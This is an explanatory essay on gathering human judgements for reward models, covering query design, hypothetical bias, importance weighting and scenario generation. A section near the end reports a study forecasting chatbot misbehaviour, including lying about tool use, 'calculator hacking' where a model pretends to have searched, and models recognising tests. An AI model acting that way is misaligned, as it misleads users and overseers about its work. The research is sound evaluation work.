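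When a person can't choose between two routes, the reason matters for the reward model. If the routes seem equally good, either choice is fine, and the answer shows that the gap in reward is small. If the picture is unreadable, the answer gives no information about the reward, and the real version of the scene could still be dangerous. An interface should therefore offer "about equal" and "can't tell" as separate answers. "About equal" answers belong in the training data, while "can't tell" answers should go to whoever maintains the generator.

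*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) added an "About Equal" answer to the choice formula. The parameter δ sets how large a difference in reward must be for people to notice it. At δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the formula gives a 46% chance of "About Equal" when the rewards are identical and 10% when they differ by 3 points. In simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

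A "can't tell" answer may not be final. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues) notes that in earlier studies people declined to answer difficult questions until they had seen enough cases to decide. A team can ask these questions again later.

Asking several people the same question helps only if their errors are independent. If each person has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 people will be wrong about 5% of the time. But if the simulator draws ice in the same colour as wet pavement, all 15 may make the same mistake. Angluin and colleagues call errors persistent if repeating a question always brings the same answer. A learner facing persistent errors has to compare answers to related questions. If people avoid the ice when the detour is 9 or 11 squares but cross it when the detour is 10, Alice should look at the map with the 10-square detour.

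### Questions that are easy as well as informative

A team can also avoid asking many hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast it should move, given only that the answer is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but few people could see the difference.

A popular acquisition function called volume removal chooses such questions because it selects for answers that should rule out the most candidate rewards, regardless of whether the person can give them. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a comparison between two identical behaviours gets the highest possible score. The method works in practice because its search usually stops at another question before reaching this useless one.

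Mutual information, which He and Dragan used to choose roads, avoids the problem. For a comparison, it can be written as

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the reward weights w that the robot considers plausible. For two identical routes, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. When Alice thinks the ice penalty is 0 or 4 points, the first term for the ten-square detour is 1 bit and the second is 0.53 bits, so the difference is the 0.47 bits above.

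In four simulated tasks, this rule learned rewards faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules with people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Volume removal tends to ask hard questions, so this comparison doesn't show how much easier the mutual-information questions were than random ones. In the simulations, the mutual-information questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

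The method also includes a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question has a penalty, measured in the same units as information, which can reflect how long the question takes or how hard it is to interpret. The robot should stop when no available question provides more information than its penalty. If Alice sets the penalty at 0.05 bits, she will ask about the ten-square detour while the question provides 0.47 bits, and stop long before it provides only 0.007.

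However, the rule measures a question's difficulty with the choice formula, which depends only on the gap in reward. A question with a large gap therefore counts as easy even if the map is blurry. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of people.

Another approach is to show people the whole range and ask them to mark the boundary. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) generated rows of images that gradually changed from one category to another, such as from a 0 to an 8, and annotators marked where the category changed. When a program made the marks instead of a person, a classifier learned more from each mark than from a label on a single image.

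People were less precise. Ten people each marked ten rows from each of three collections, and their marks differed from the average by about one image for house numbers, four for handwritten digits and nine for shoes and bags. They saw no change of category in 8 of the 30 rows, 5 of them from shoes and bags, where the generator was weakest. In a separate test with artificial errors, the advantage over ordinary labels disappeared once the marks were off by four or five images. When a person marked the rows for ten questions, there was a small gain on all three collections, but only the gain for handwritten digits was statistically significant.

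Alice could use this method for ice by showing people a row of maps whose detours grow from 1 to 30 squares and asking them to mark where they would start crossing the ice instead. One mark would replace several comparisons, as long as only the length of the detour changes along the row and people can see the ice in every map.

A system can also vary the format from one question to the next. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a robot that can ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration. The robot chooses a format based on how much it has learned from that format so far, how much effort answering takes and how likely the person is to respond. They tested the method only in simulation. It assumes that every response is accurate, so it doesn't yet account for some formats being harder to answer correctly.

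### Options with too little in common

Unlike Bradley and Terry's formula, the response model that Nadagouda and colleagues built into Info-Synth, their method for synthesising comparisons, allows for options that are too different. It assumes that people judge how far each option is from their ideal, with an error that grows in proportion to the squared distance. The chance that they prefer option p to option q is

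P(p preferred) = sigmoid((D_q − D_p) / (σ · √(D_q² + D_p²)))

where D_p and D_q are the squared distances from the person's ideal, and σ sets the amount of noise. If both distances double, the answer is no more reliable than before, so making a scenario bigger no longer helps.

Suppose a person would like the robot to move at 5.5 metres per second, and σ is 0.5. The model gives these chances of picking the closer speed:

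| Choice of speeds | Chance of picking the closer one |
|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 73% |
| 4.5 or 5.5 | 88% |
| 0 or 10 | 63% |

A person's choice between a robot that doesn't move and one that races around is nearly arbitrary, because both are so far from what the person wants.

Info-Synth was tested on artificial data, summaries of Reddit posts and the settings of a simulated robot. On artificial data, it estimated preferences better than random questions and an earlier synthesis method did. The earlier method did almost as well when noise was very low, but clearly worse when it was higher. A version of Info-Synth restricted to existing pairs predicted one user's choices between Reddit summaries about as well as a search through all the pairs, and it selected questions much faster. In the robot's path-following task, Info-Synth led to the lowest tracking errors in every experiment, although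 searching a pool of candidates sometimes did about as well.

These experiments compared ways of choosing questions, but they didn't test the model's main assumption, that people's answers become less reliable when the options are very different. A team can check this easily by asking a few people to make the same moderate and extreme comparisons twice, some days apart. If people answer the extreme ones less consistently, the team should limit how extreme the comparisons in its search can be.

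### When nothing is at stake

A clear and easy question can still get a misleading answer if the answer has no consequences. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and study it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people actually pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 such comparisons from 50 papers and found that hypothetical amounts averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

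Averages like these depend heavily on a few extreme cases, and the bias doesn't appear in every kind of experiment. The studies also concern money, so the figures don't carry over directly to robots or chatbots. But the situation is similar, because a person who judges a map on a screen doesn't have to sit through the detour.

Exaggerated judgements cause trouble when people exaggerate one part of the reward more than another. If they exaggerated every part by the same factor, the ranking of routes would stay the same, and so would the robot's behaviour. Suppose crossing a square of ice really loses 2 points, as much as a 10-square detour, but people looking at a screen say they would accept a 20-square detour to avoid it. The reward model then learns a penalty of 4 points. On a real trip where avoiding the ice takes a 15-square detour, the robot goes around and loses 3 points, when crossing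 would have lost 2.

More judgements of the same kind wouldn't help, but economists have tried two corrections that a labelling team could copy. In "cheap talk", the interviewer explains beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In a certainty correction, researchers ask people how sure they are and give less weight to answers they are unsure of.

Alice can also measure the bias on cases that occur both in the simulator and in deployment. If people accept detours around grass twice as long in the simulator as they do on real trips, she has reason to suspect their answers about ice too. She can't be sure the same factor applies, because people might exaggerate danger more than inconvenience. A few real icy trips would help settle the question, even if there are far too few to train the reward model.

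### When a less reliable judgement is still worth buying

Judgements on proposed scenarios can be slower and less reliable than judgements on logged cases and still be the better purchase. Suppose each answer on a proposed scenario has a probability r of coming out reversed. A person who would otherwise choose A with probability s now chooses it with probability

r + (1 − 2r)s

If a fraction r of answers are reversed, a change in the reward weights moves the probability of a given answer only (1 − 2r) times as far. Near indifference, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of that movement, so reversals multiply the information by (1 − 2r)². An answer keeps 16% of its information at a flip rate of 0.3 and none at 0.5.

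Some proposals also fail to test the feature at all, because the two options don't really differ in it or people can't see the difference. Let q be the share that do test it, and p the share of passive cases that do. Proposed scenarios then provide more information for the money when

p < q(1 − 2r)² × (cost of a passive judgement / cost of a proposed one)

The thresholds below are for a proposed judgement that takes 90 seconds, as Rahtz and colleagues reported for a sketch, and a passive one that takes an assumed 10 seconds.

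| Flip rate r | Answers needed to match one reliable answer | Threshold for p if q = 1 | Threshold for p if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With a flip rate of 0.3 and no wasted proposals, proposals are better than passive collection only for features that appear in fewer than 1.8% of passive cases. Grass appears on every second trip, so passive collection is better for it. Ice appears on one trip in 10,000, so proposals are better even at a flip rate of 0.4. The exact numbers matter mainly for features that appear in a few cases out of a hundred.

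The 90-second figure may be too pessimistic, because a sketch scores every frame of a clip and so contains more information than a single comparison. At 51 seconds, the threshold would be 3.1%. The formula also leaves out reversals in passive answers. If their flip rate is 0.1, the threshold at 90 seconds rises from 1.8% to 2.8%.

Alice can estimate the flip rate r by mixing in questions with an obvious answer, such as two dry routes of which one is much longer. With 100 of these questions and a flip rate of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.05. Rates one standard error away, 0.25 and 0.35, give thresholds of 2.8% and 1.0%, which is precise enough for most decisions. People may make more mistakes on strange maps, so she should make the maps in the obvious questions look as strange as the proposed ones. The formula doesn't cover hypothetical bias, which shifts answers in one direction instead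 of reversing them at random.

Using proposed scenarios takes time for the generator as well as for the judgements. Suppose Alice wants the equivalent of 16 reliable comparisons on a feature, all of them near indifference. At a flip rate of 0.3, she needs 100 judgements on proposed scenarios, which take 2.5 hours. The time she would need for passive judgements depends on how common the feature is. Proposed scenarios save time overall only if she spends less than the difference on the generator.

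| How often the feature occurs | Passive judging | Proposed judging | Left for the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44 hours | 2.5 hours | 42 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 444 hours | 2.5 hours | 442 hours |

A world model that takes 160 person-hours of exploration, as in the 3D study, saves at least that much labor if it is used for one feature that occurs once in 10,000 cases, four that occur once in 1,000, or 83 that occur once in 100. This doesn't count computing, which takes about 2,700 GPU-hours for each version of the arena. If Alice already has a simulator and only has to add ice to it, one feature might save enough labor to justify the work.

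Searching the logs first can make passive collection the better choice. With the filter for temperature and wheel slip, 16 useful passive judgements on ice take 5.6 hours instead of 444. A generator would have to take less than about three hours to beat that, so a team with enough logged trips should build the filter. If the logs contain too few icy trips, even a generator that takes 160 hours may be faster than waiting for more.

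## Correcting for scenarios that differ from deployment

Even a reliable judgement that is easy to get is wasted if it doesn't improve the reward model in situations that the system will face. Reddy and colleagues saw this with ReQueST, which generates behaviour in a learned world model. ReQueST greatly outperformed the baselines in navigation and on handwritten digits when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. When they tested the reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse on both tasks. Some of the judgements collected with ReQueST concerned situations that didn't appear in that test, whereas all of the baselines' judgements concerned situations that did.

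### How realistic a proposal should be

ReQueST has a setting, λ, that controls how far its proposals can stray from realistic behaviour. Its search maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where τ is a sequence of behaviour, J(τ) is its score on the acquisition function, and p(τ) is its probability under the world model. At λ = 0, the search ignores realism. At the other extreme, which the researchers label λ = ∞, every step has to follow from the previous one as the world model predicts. They tried different values in all three tasks.

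| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The agent starts in the opposite corner | λ = 0 |
| Handwritten digits | The test uses different digits | An intermediate value |
| Racing game | None | λ = ∞ |

The navigation experiment was a planned check and covered only the two extremes. Each query was a single step from the starting corner, and a realistic step covers at most a hundredth of the square's width, so realistic queries could not reach the trap on the far side. In the racing game, by contrast, the search for novelty at λ = 0 drove the car into the white void at the edge of the map, where judgements are of little use. The users were programs, so these results don't reflect the extra trouble people have with strange scenes.

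Proposals can also help when conditions stay the same. In the racing game, they supplied the examples of unsafe driving that the baselines' runs lacked. Proposals are therefore useful when passive data lack situations that matter in deployment, either because conditions will change or because the system's own behaviour rarely leads to them. The search should depart from realistic cases only as far as necessary to reach those situations. For example, Alice needs scenarios with ice on the streets her robot uses, but she doesn't need a street with a hundred icy squares in a row.

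### Weighting judgements by how often cases occur

Even realistic icy maps will be far more common in Alice's training data than on her robot's trips. Statisticians correct for this kind of mismatch with importance weights:

deployment loss = average over proposed scenarios of (deployment frequency / proposal frequency) × loss

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicts the judgement on a case. A case that is ten times as common among the proposals as in deployment gets a weight of 0.1.

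Suppose Alice expands to a colder city, where one trip in 1,000 is icy. She has 1,000 judgements, half on icy maps that she built and half on ice-free trips. Each icy judgement gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Together, the 500 icy judgements make up only 0.1% of the total weight, even though they are half of the data.

The weights also make the average less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

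(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For Alice's data, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,996, or about 501. Her weighted average is about as precise as one from 501 random trips, so she didn't need the icy maps for this purpose.

The weights are more useful for estimating how often a failure will occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't reveal its probability. Alice's simulator puts lava on the short route in one of every 25 random maps, but her robot meets it there on one real trip in 5,000, so each lava map gets a weight of 0.005. If the robot drives through lava on 30 of 1,000 random maps, the estimated rate in deployment is 30 × 0.005 / 1,000, or 1.5 trips in 10,000. She would need about 200,000 real trips to record 30 such failures.

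This method fails if the generator never produces some cases that occur in deployment. Suppose 2% of trips are foggy, the reward model misjudges half of them, and the simulator has no fog. The weighted estimate of the error rate will be one percentage point too low, however many maps Alice uses, and she won't be able to detect the gap from her data.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when a case is very rare among the proposals. If one proposed map in 10,000 is foggy, each foggy map gets a weight of 200. A sample of 1,000 maps has a 90% chance of containing no fog at all, and if it contains one foggy map, that map makes up 17% of the total weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such weights can make an estimate collapse even when the proposals contain many more failures than deployment does.

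*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves an upper bound on the error of a reward model trained with importance weights. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. If the largest weight is 100 times bigger, the same guarantee takes about 10,000 times as many judgements. The actual error may be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

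Mixing in logged cases prevents extreme weights. If a fraction α of the judged cases are random log cases, the weight of any case is

deployment frequency / (α × deployment frequency + (1 − α) × proposal frequency)

which can't exceed 1/α. With 20% random log cases, no weight is larger than 5, and fog will turn up in the training data even if the simulator can't produce it.

Alice can estimate the weights by sorting her cases into a few groups, such as icy, wet and dry, and dividing each group's share of the logs by its share of the judged cases. This is harder for camera images or conversations, which don't fall into obvious groups. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) explains that estimating the two shares separately and then dividing them tends to work poorly when cases have many features, and presents a method that estimates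 the ratio directly.

The correction also assumes that people would give the same answer to a case wherever it came from. If they exaggerate the danger of ice when they see it on a screen, the weighted judgements will contain the same exaggeration.

### Whether to use the weights in training

With enough data, importance weights are the best choice for training only if the reward model is too simple to fit every case. If it can fit them all, equal weights are best. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between these two. These results come from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000).

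Suppose Alice's reward model has a single feature for slippery squares, which covers both ice and wet leaves. The true penalty is 4 points for ice and 0.5 for wet leaves. People rate the squares directly, and the model learns the average rating. If half of the slippery squares in the training data are icy, it learns a penalty of 2.25 points. The robot loses 0.2 points per square of detour, so it will go up to 11 squares out of its way to avoid wet leaves, even though a detour of more than 2.5 squares isn't worthwhile. If only one slippery square in 1,000 is icy in deployment, importance weights lower the penalty to about 0.50. The robot then handles leaves correctly but crosses ice to save three squares, when it should accept a detour of up to 20.

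A separate feature for ice would solve the problem by letting the model learn both penalties. Importance weights would then only discard information about ice. They could even remove the most useful judgements. For example, comparing a small red cube with a large blue one can separate size from colour, but the comparison gets zero weight if such a pair never occurs in deployment.

Neural networks can usually fit their training data closely, so weights tend to have less effect on them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it learned all four by about step 70. In the simplified model they used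 to explain this, training ends with the same result with or without weights, and the weights change only the order of learning. Weighting may therefore have little effect on a reward model trained to convergence, but could have a large effect if training stops early.

Weighting can also make a neural network worse. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied algorithms that choose cases from a fixed pool. Such algorithms pick unusually hard cases, so the average loss on those cases overstates the loss on the whole pool. Of 15 widely cited papers on choosing images for neural networks, two mentioned this bias and none corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues derived a weight that removes it:

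v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

N is the number of cases in the pool, M is the number judged, and q is the probability that the algorithm would make its m-th pick. If it picks at random, every weight is 1. If it picks 100 cases from a pool of 10,000 and its first pick is ten times as likely as under random choice, that case gets a weight of 0.11.

The weights clearly improved a linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, even though they removed the bias as intended. Farquhar and colleagues explain that overfitting makes a flexible network's training loss too low, while choosing hard cases makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so removing one can do harm. The weights caused no such problem when used to measure the loss of a finished model, and the researchers recommend them for that purpose.

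For the correction to work fully, the algorithm has to give every case in the pool some chance of selection. It could pick the highest-scoring case 90% of the time and a random case otherwise, but with 100 picks from 10,000 cases, only about ten would be random. Those would get weights of about 10 and the others weights close to zero, so the effective sample size would be about 10. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest making the probability of each case rise smoothly with its score, which can avoid such extreme weights.

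### Weighting by what a mistake costs

Importance weights measure how often a case occurs, but regret also depends on how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose an ordinary mistake by Alice's robot wastes a few seconds, while a mistake on ice can break the robot and loses 1,000 times as much reward. Multiplying the icy weight of 0.002 by 1,000 gives 2, almost the same as the 1.998 for ice-free trips. The icy judgements then make up about half of the total weight, and the effective sample size returns to almost 1,000, so Alice could have left her data unweighted.

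Every unweighted mix of cases therefore implies a view about what mistakes cost. If a situation makes up a fraction p of deployment and a fraction m of the training data, training without weights treats an error there as

(m / (1 − m)) × ((1 − p) / p)

times as costly as an error elsewhere. For Alice's colder city, with p at 0.1%, this gives:

| Icy share of the training data | Implied cost of an icy error, relative to an ordinary one |
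|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 111 |
| 50% | 999 |
| 90% | 8,991 |

A team can use this table in reverse by estimating the cost ratio for mistakes and reading off the mix. The mix depends heavily on that estimate. Icy cases should make up 9% of the training weight at a cost ratio of 100 and 91% at 10,000. If Alice is unsure of the ratio by a factor of ten, she should train reward models with several mixes and compare their regret.

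Collecting judgements in roughly the right proportions is better than correcting the proportions with weights afterwards. If Alice has 100 icy judgements and 900 others, she can give each icy one a weight of 9 to reach an even split, but the effective sample size falls to 360. Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about measuring a model's loss. The ideal algorithm picks each case in the pool with probability proportional to its loss, so it picks more cases from common situations and more high-loss mistakes.

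Alice can stop collecting judgements about ice once she knows its penalty well enough to choose the right routes, however costly a mistake on ice is. Weighting by cost also can't fix her use of a single feature for all slippery squares. With a cost ratio of 1,000, that feature again gets a penalty of 2.25, which is wrong for both ice and leaves.

### When training changes the deployment distribution

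Alice can count icy trips in her logs because the weather doesn't depend on her reward model. But her robot's routes do depend on it, just as a chatbot's answers depend on its reward model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that changes in behaviour caused by optimizing a reward model are the main reason it can lead to large regret despite a low error on its training distribution.

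Ackermann and colleagues used importance weights to correct for this in language models. Their reward model learned from comparisons between answers by the original model. After training a new model against it, they retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on answers that the new model was likely to give:

weight = (P_new(A) × P_new(B)) / (P_old(A) × P_old(B))

P_new and P_old are the two models' probabilities of writing each answer. The method needs no new judgements. The weights don't have to be estimated, because a language model can compute the probability of any answer.

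A larger reward model replaced the human judge. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the standard method produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 63% of the time, compared with 74% after two rounds of correction. In a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points.

The weights themselves may explain little of this. Ratios of probabilities for whole answers can be enormous, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also penalised the model for moving away from the previous round's model, rather than from the original model as is standard. In a single run of each version, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the weights brought it to 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two. The method works, but it is weak evidence that importance weights alone can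 make old judgements fit new behaviour. Collecting some judgements on the new behaviour is safer where possible.

### Keeping some deployment cases for testing

Alice has to choose a mix of cases and decide whether to weight them and how much to flatten the weights. To compare the options fairly, she needs test cases that resemble deployment, not a random part of her training data. Sugiyama and colleagues warn that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, gives heavily biased scores when the training cases come from a different distribution than the deployment cases.

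He and Dragan let the algorithm propose any road from the development set but none from the deployment set, which they used only to measure regret. If it could have proposed deployment roads, the designers would have revised the reward on some of the same roads later used to test it, and the results would have looked too good.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies a similar separation to reward models for chatbots. The study trains each reward model on one collection of preferences, then tests it on held-out cases from that collection to measure whether it has learned those preferences. It also tests the model on other collections, with different questions, answer styles and annotator rules, to measure whether the learned preferences are useful elsewhere. The study uses no examples from these other collections for training or tuning.

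Reward models can handle such changes poorly. Each item in the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) has four answers in different styles and four requests, each best met by a different answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Language models wrote the requests, so the figure doesn't predict accuracy with real users.

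A random test set has too few rare cases. Among 1,000 random trips in the colder city, Alice can expect one with ice. She could search the logs for 50 real icy trips, add them to the test set, and give them a low weight when she calculates the overall error rate. If the reward model is wrong about 10% of icy trips, her estimate of that rate from 50 trips will have a standard error of about four percentage points.

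If real icy trips are scarce, they are usually better used for testing than for training, because simulated trips can replace them only in training.

### Building scenarios from real traffic

A team can also avoid much of the mismatch by starting from real cases and changing as little as possible. In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues began each clip from a recorded state because their search produced incomprehensible scenes, even at high values of λ, when it generated the whole clip from scratch.

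OpenAI has tested a similar idea on a much larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new chatbot will misbehave. The researchers took random conversations with the previous model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The researchers used the results to measure behaviour, not to train a reward model, but the method could also supply cases for people to judge.

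They compared these forecasts with forecasts from "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, forecasts from random conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and forecasts from the challenging prompts in 7 of 13. Difficult cases can expose failures but are a poor guide to how common those failures will be.

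However, forecasts from random conversations did not beat the even simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, they were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. They did better only in categories with large changes, where they were closer in 8 of 11.

Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error. They measured the effect of using old conversations by having GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its predecessor's use and its own, then comparing the rates of misbehaviour. They measured the effect of an unrealistic test environment by comparing GPT-5.4's new responses in its own conversations with its behaviour in actual use. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving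 as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Importance weights can correct only the error from old conversations, because they change how much each case counts, not its content. To make the environment more realistic, the researchers worked on coding tasks in which a second model imitates the software tools. At first, an AI judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

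Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, and people would then be judging behaviour that doesn't occur in deployment. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of sessions from traditional evaluations. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also use real traffic and avoid this problem, so the contrast applies mainly to hand-written and synthetic tests.

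The age of the traffic matters too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's recent ones. Their forecasts for three recent models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tool use, which are largely absent from WildChat, than for other kinds. A team that builds scenarios from old logs should therefore check which uses of its product are new.

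A random sample of real traffic will still miss very rare failures. To estimate how common these are, Williams and colleagues suggest selecting conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting for the selection. This correction is another use of importance weights.

Alice can also edit recorded cases, for example by adding ice to the short route in 500 trips and leaving the streets, distances and pedestrians unchanged. Everything except the ice then occurs about as often as in deployment, so the weight depends only on how common ice is. She should pick trips from cold days, unless she wants to separate ice from features that usually come with it, such as empty pavements.

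Before she pays for judgements on these maps, she can copy OpenAI's check on its test environment by replaying some real icy trips in the simulator with the same robot software. If the simulated robot stops cleanly where the real one skidded, she has to fix the simulator, because no choice of weights will correct the judgements.

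## Looking for features that no generator varied

Alice can check her simulated ice against real icy trips because she already knows that ice matters, but she can't do the same for a feature nobody has thought of. Suppose people strongly object when the robot cuts between a blind person and their guide dog, and neither Alice's simulator nor her reward model can represent dogs. An acquisition function can only rank maps that the simulator can build, and none of those will contain a dog, so neither a better acquisition function nor a larger budget will find the problem.

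### Six features and a few objects to move

The driving task that He and Dragan used shows how such gaps arise. Its reward had six features, which the researchers wrote by hand.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Speed | How far the car is from its target speed |
| Control | How hard the car steers, accelerates and brakes |
| Lane | How far the car is from the centre of the target lane |
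| Car | How close the car is to other vehicles |
| Obstacle | How close the car is to traffic cones |
| Fence | How far the car is outside the edge of the road |

To make a new road, the algorithm could change only where the cones stood and where the other cars started, and those cars then drove straight ahead at a constant speed. So none of the 274,000 development roads could contain a cyclist, a wet surface or a car that brakes suddenly.

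The method assumed that some choice of the six weights gives good behaviour on every road, in development and in deployment. Suppose passengers want a gap of 10 metres to the next car on a dry road and 20 metres on a wet one. If every development road is dry, the designer soon settles on weights that give 10 metres. The algorithm's uncertainty about the weights falls close to zero, so the search appears to have succeeded, but the car follows too closely on wet roads.

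He and Dragan warn about this. If deployment can differ drastically from the development set, the robot faces "unanticipated failures after deployment".

### Adding a feature late

A designer who notices a missing feature can still add it, and He and Dragan describe how to do this without throwing away earlier work. Suppose a designer has revised the weights on nine roads and adds a seventh feature on the tenth. The nine earlier answers contain six weights each, but the belief about the true reward now has to cover seven. The program goes back to the behaviour that each earlier answer produced, computes all seven feature values for it, and rebuilds the belief from the start:

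P(w | all answers) ∝ P(w) × the product over answers i of exp(β · w · φᵢ) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of seven weights, P(w) is the belief about w before any answers, and φᵢ is the list of seven feature values for the behaviour that answer i produced. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every answer the designer could have given.

The old answers may already contain a lot of evidence about a new feature's weight. Suppose Alice adds steepness as a feature after 1,000 comparisons. If her maps store the height of each square, she can compute the climb on every old route and estimate the weight from whether people avoided steep ones. If all the old maps were flat, steepness cancels out of every comparison and its weight stays at its initial value.

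Suppose the old maps had slopes, but the screen showed them from above, so people couldn't see the slopes and chose without regard to them. The recalculation will make it look as if slope doesn't matter to them. Alice should therefore reuse an old judgement for a new feature only if the person could see that feature. She also has to store the full scenarios, because she can't calculate a new feature from the old feature values alone.

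### What edited text teaches about the words nobody edited

Research on text classifiers shows what can happen to features that a generator doesn't vary. In counterfactual data augmentation, people or programs edit existing examples so that the correct answer changes, then add the edited versions to the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes.

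A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 80% of other original reviews correctly, but only 51% of the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. It had learned, among other things, to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to 84% on originals and 87% on rewrites. Because the editors had reversed the verdict but kept words like "horror", those words appeared equally often with both verdicts and no longer predicted either. Training on both versions also helped with other kinds of text. BERT, a neural language model, classified 85% of Amazon product reviews correctly after training on the mixed data, compared with 80% after training on the same number of original film reviews.

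Nobody had to list "horror" as a misleading word, because leaving it unedited was enough. But leaving words unedited can also teach a model to ignore words that should count. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a woman whose two children are eating pizza. It follows that "The two children are eating something", and an editor can make this sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that sees only edits of this type can learn to check only the verb. It will then accept "The three children are eating something", even though there are only two children.

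Joshi and He analysed a linear model in which some cues determine the answer and others merely correlate with it. If editors change all the real cues, the model learns to ignore the accidental ones. If they change only some, the real cues they left alone look accidental too. When the real and accidental cues are equally strong, their formulas give an average squared error of 0.17 with no edits. Editing a quarter of the real signal raises the error to 0.30, so a narrow set of edits can be worse than none. Editing 90% of it lowers the error to 0.03.

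They found the same pattern in real data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model learned from 1,400 examples, and each edited set contained one type of edit. The table gives accuracy on four types of test examples.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
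| No edits | 75% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Replaced words | 80% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Inserted words | 68% | 79% | 66% | 55% |
| Replaced phrases | 77% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on inserted words by 4 points but lowered it on negations by 14. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy on other edits less, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of them. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words even helped with several types of edit that the model had not seen. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy rose on a different collection of sentences.

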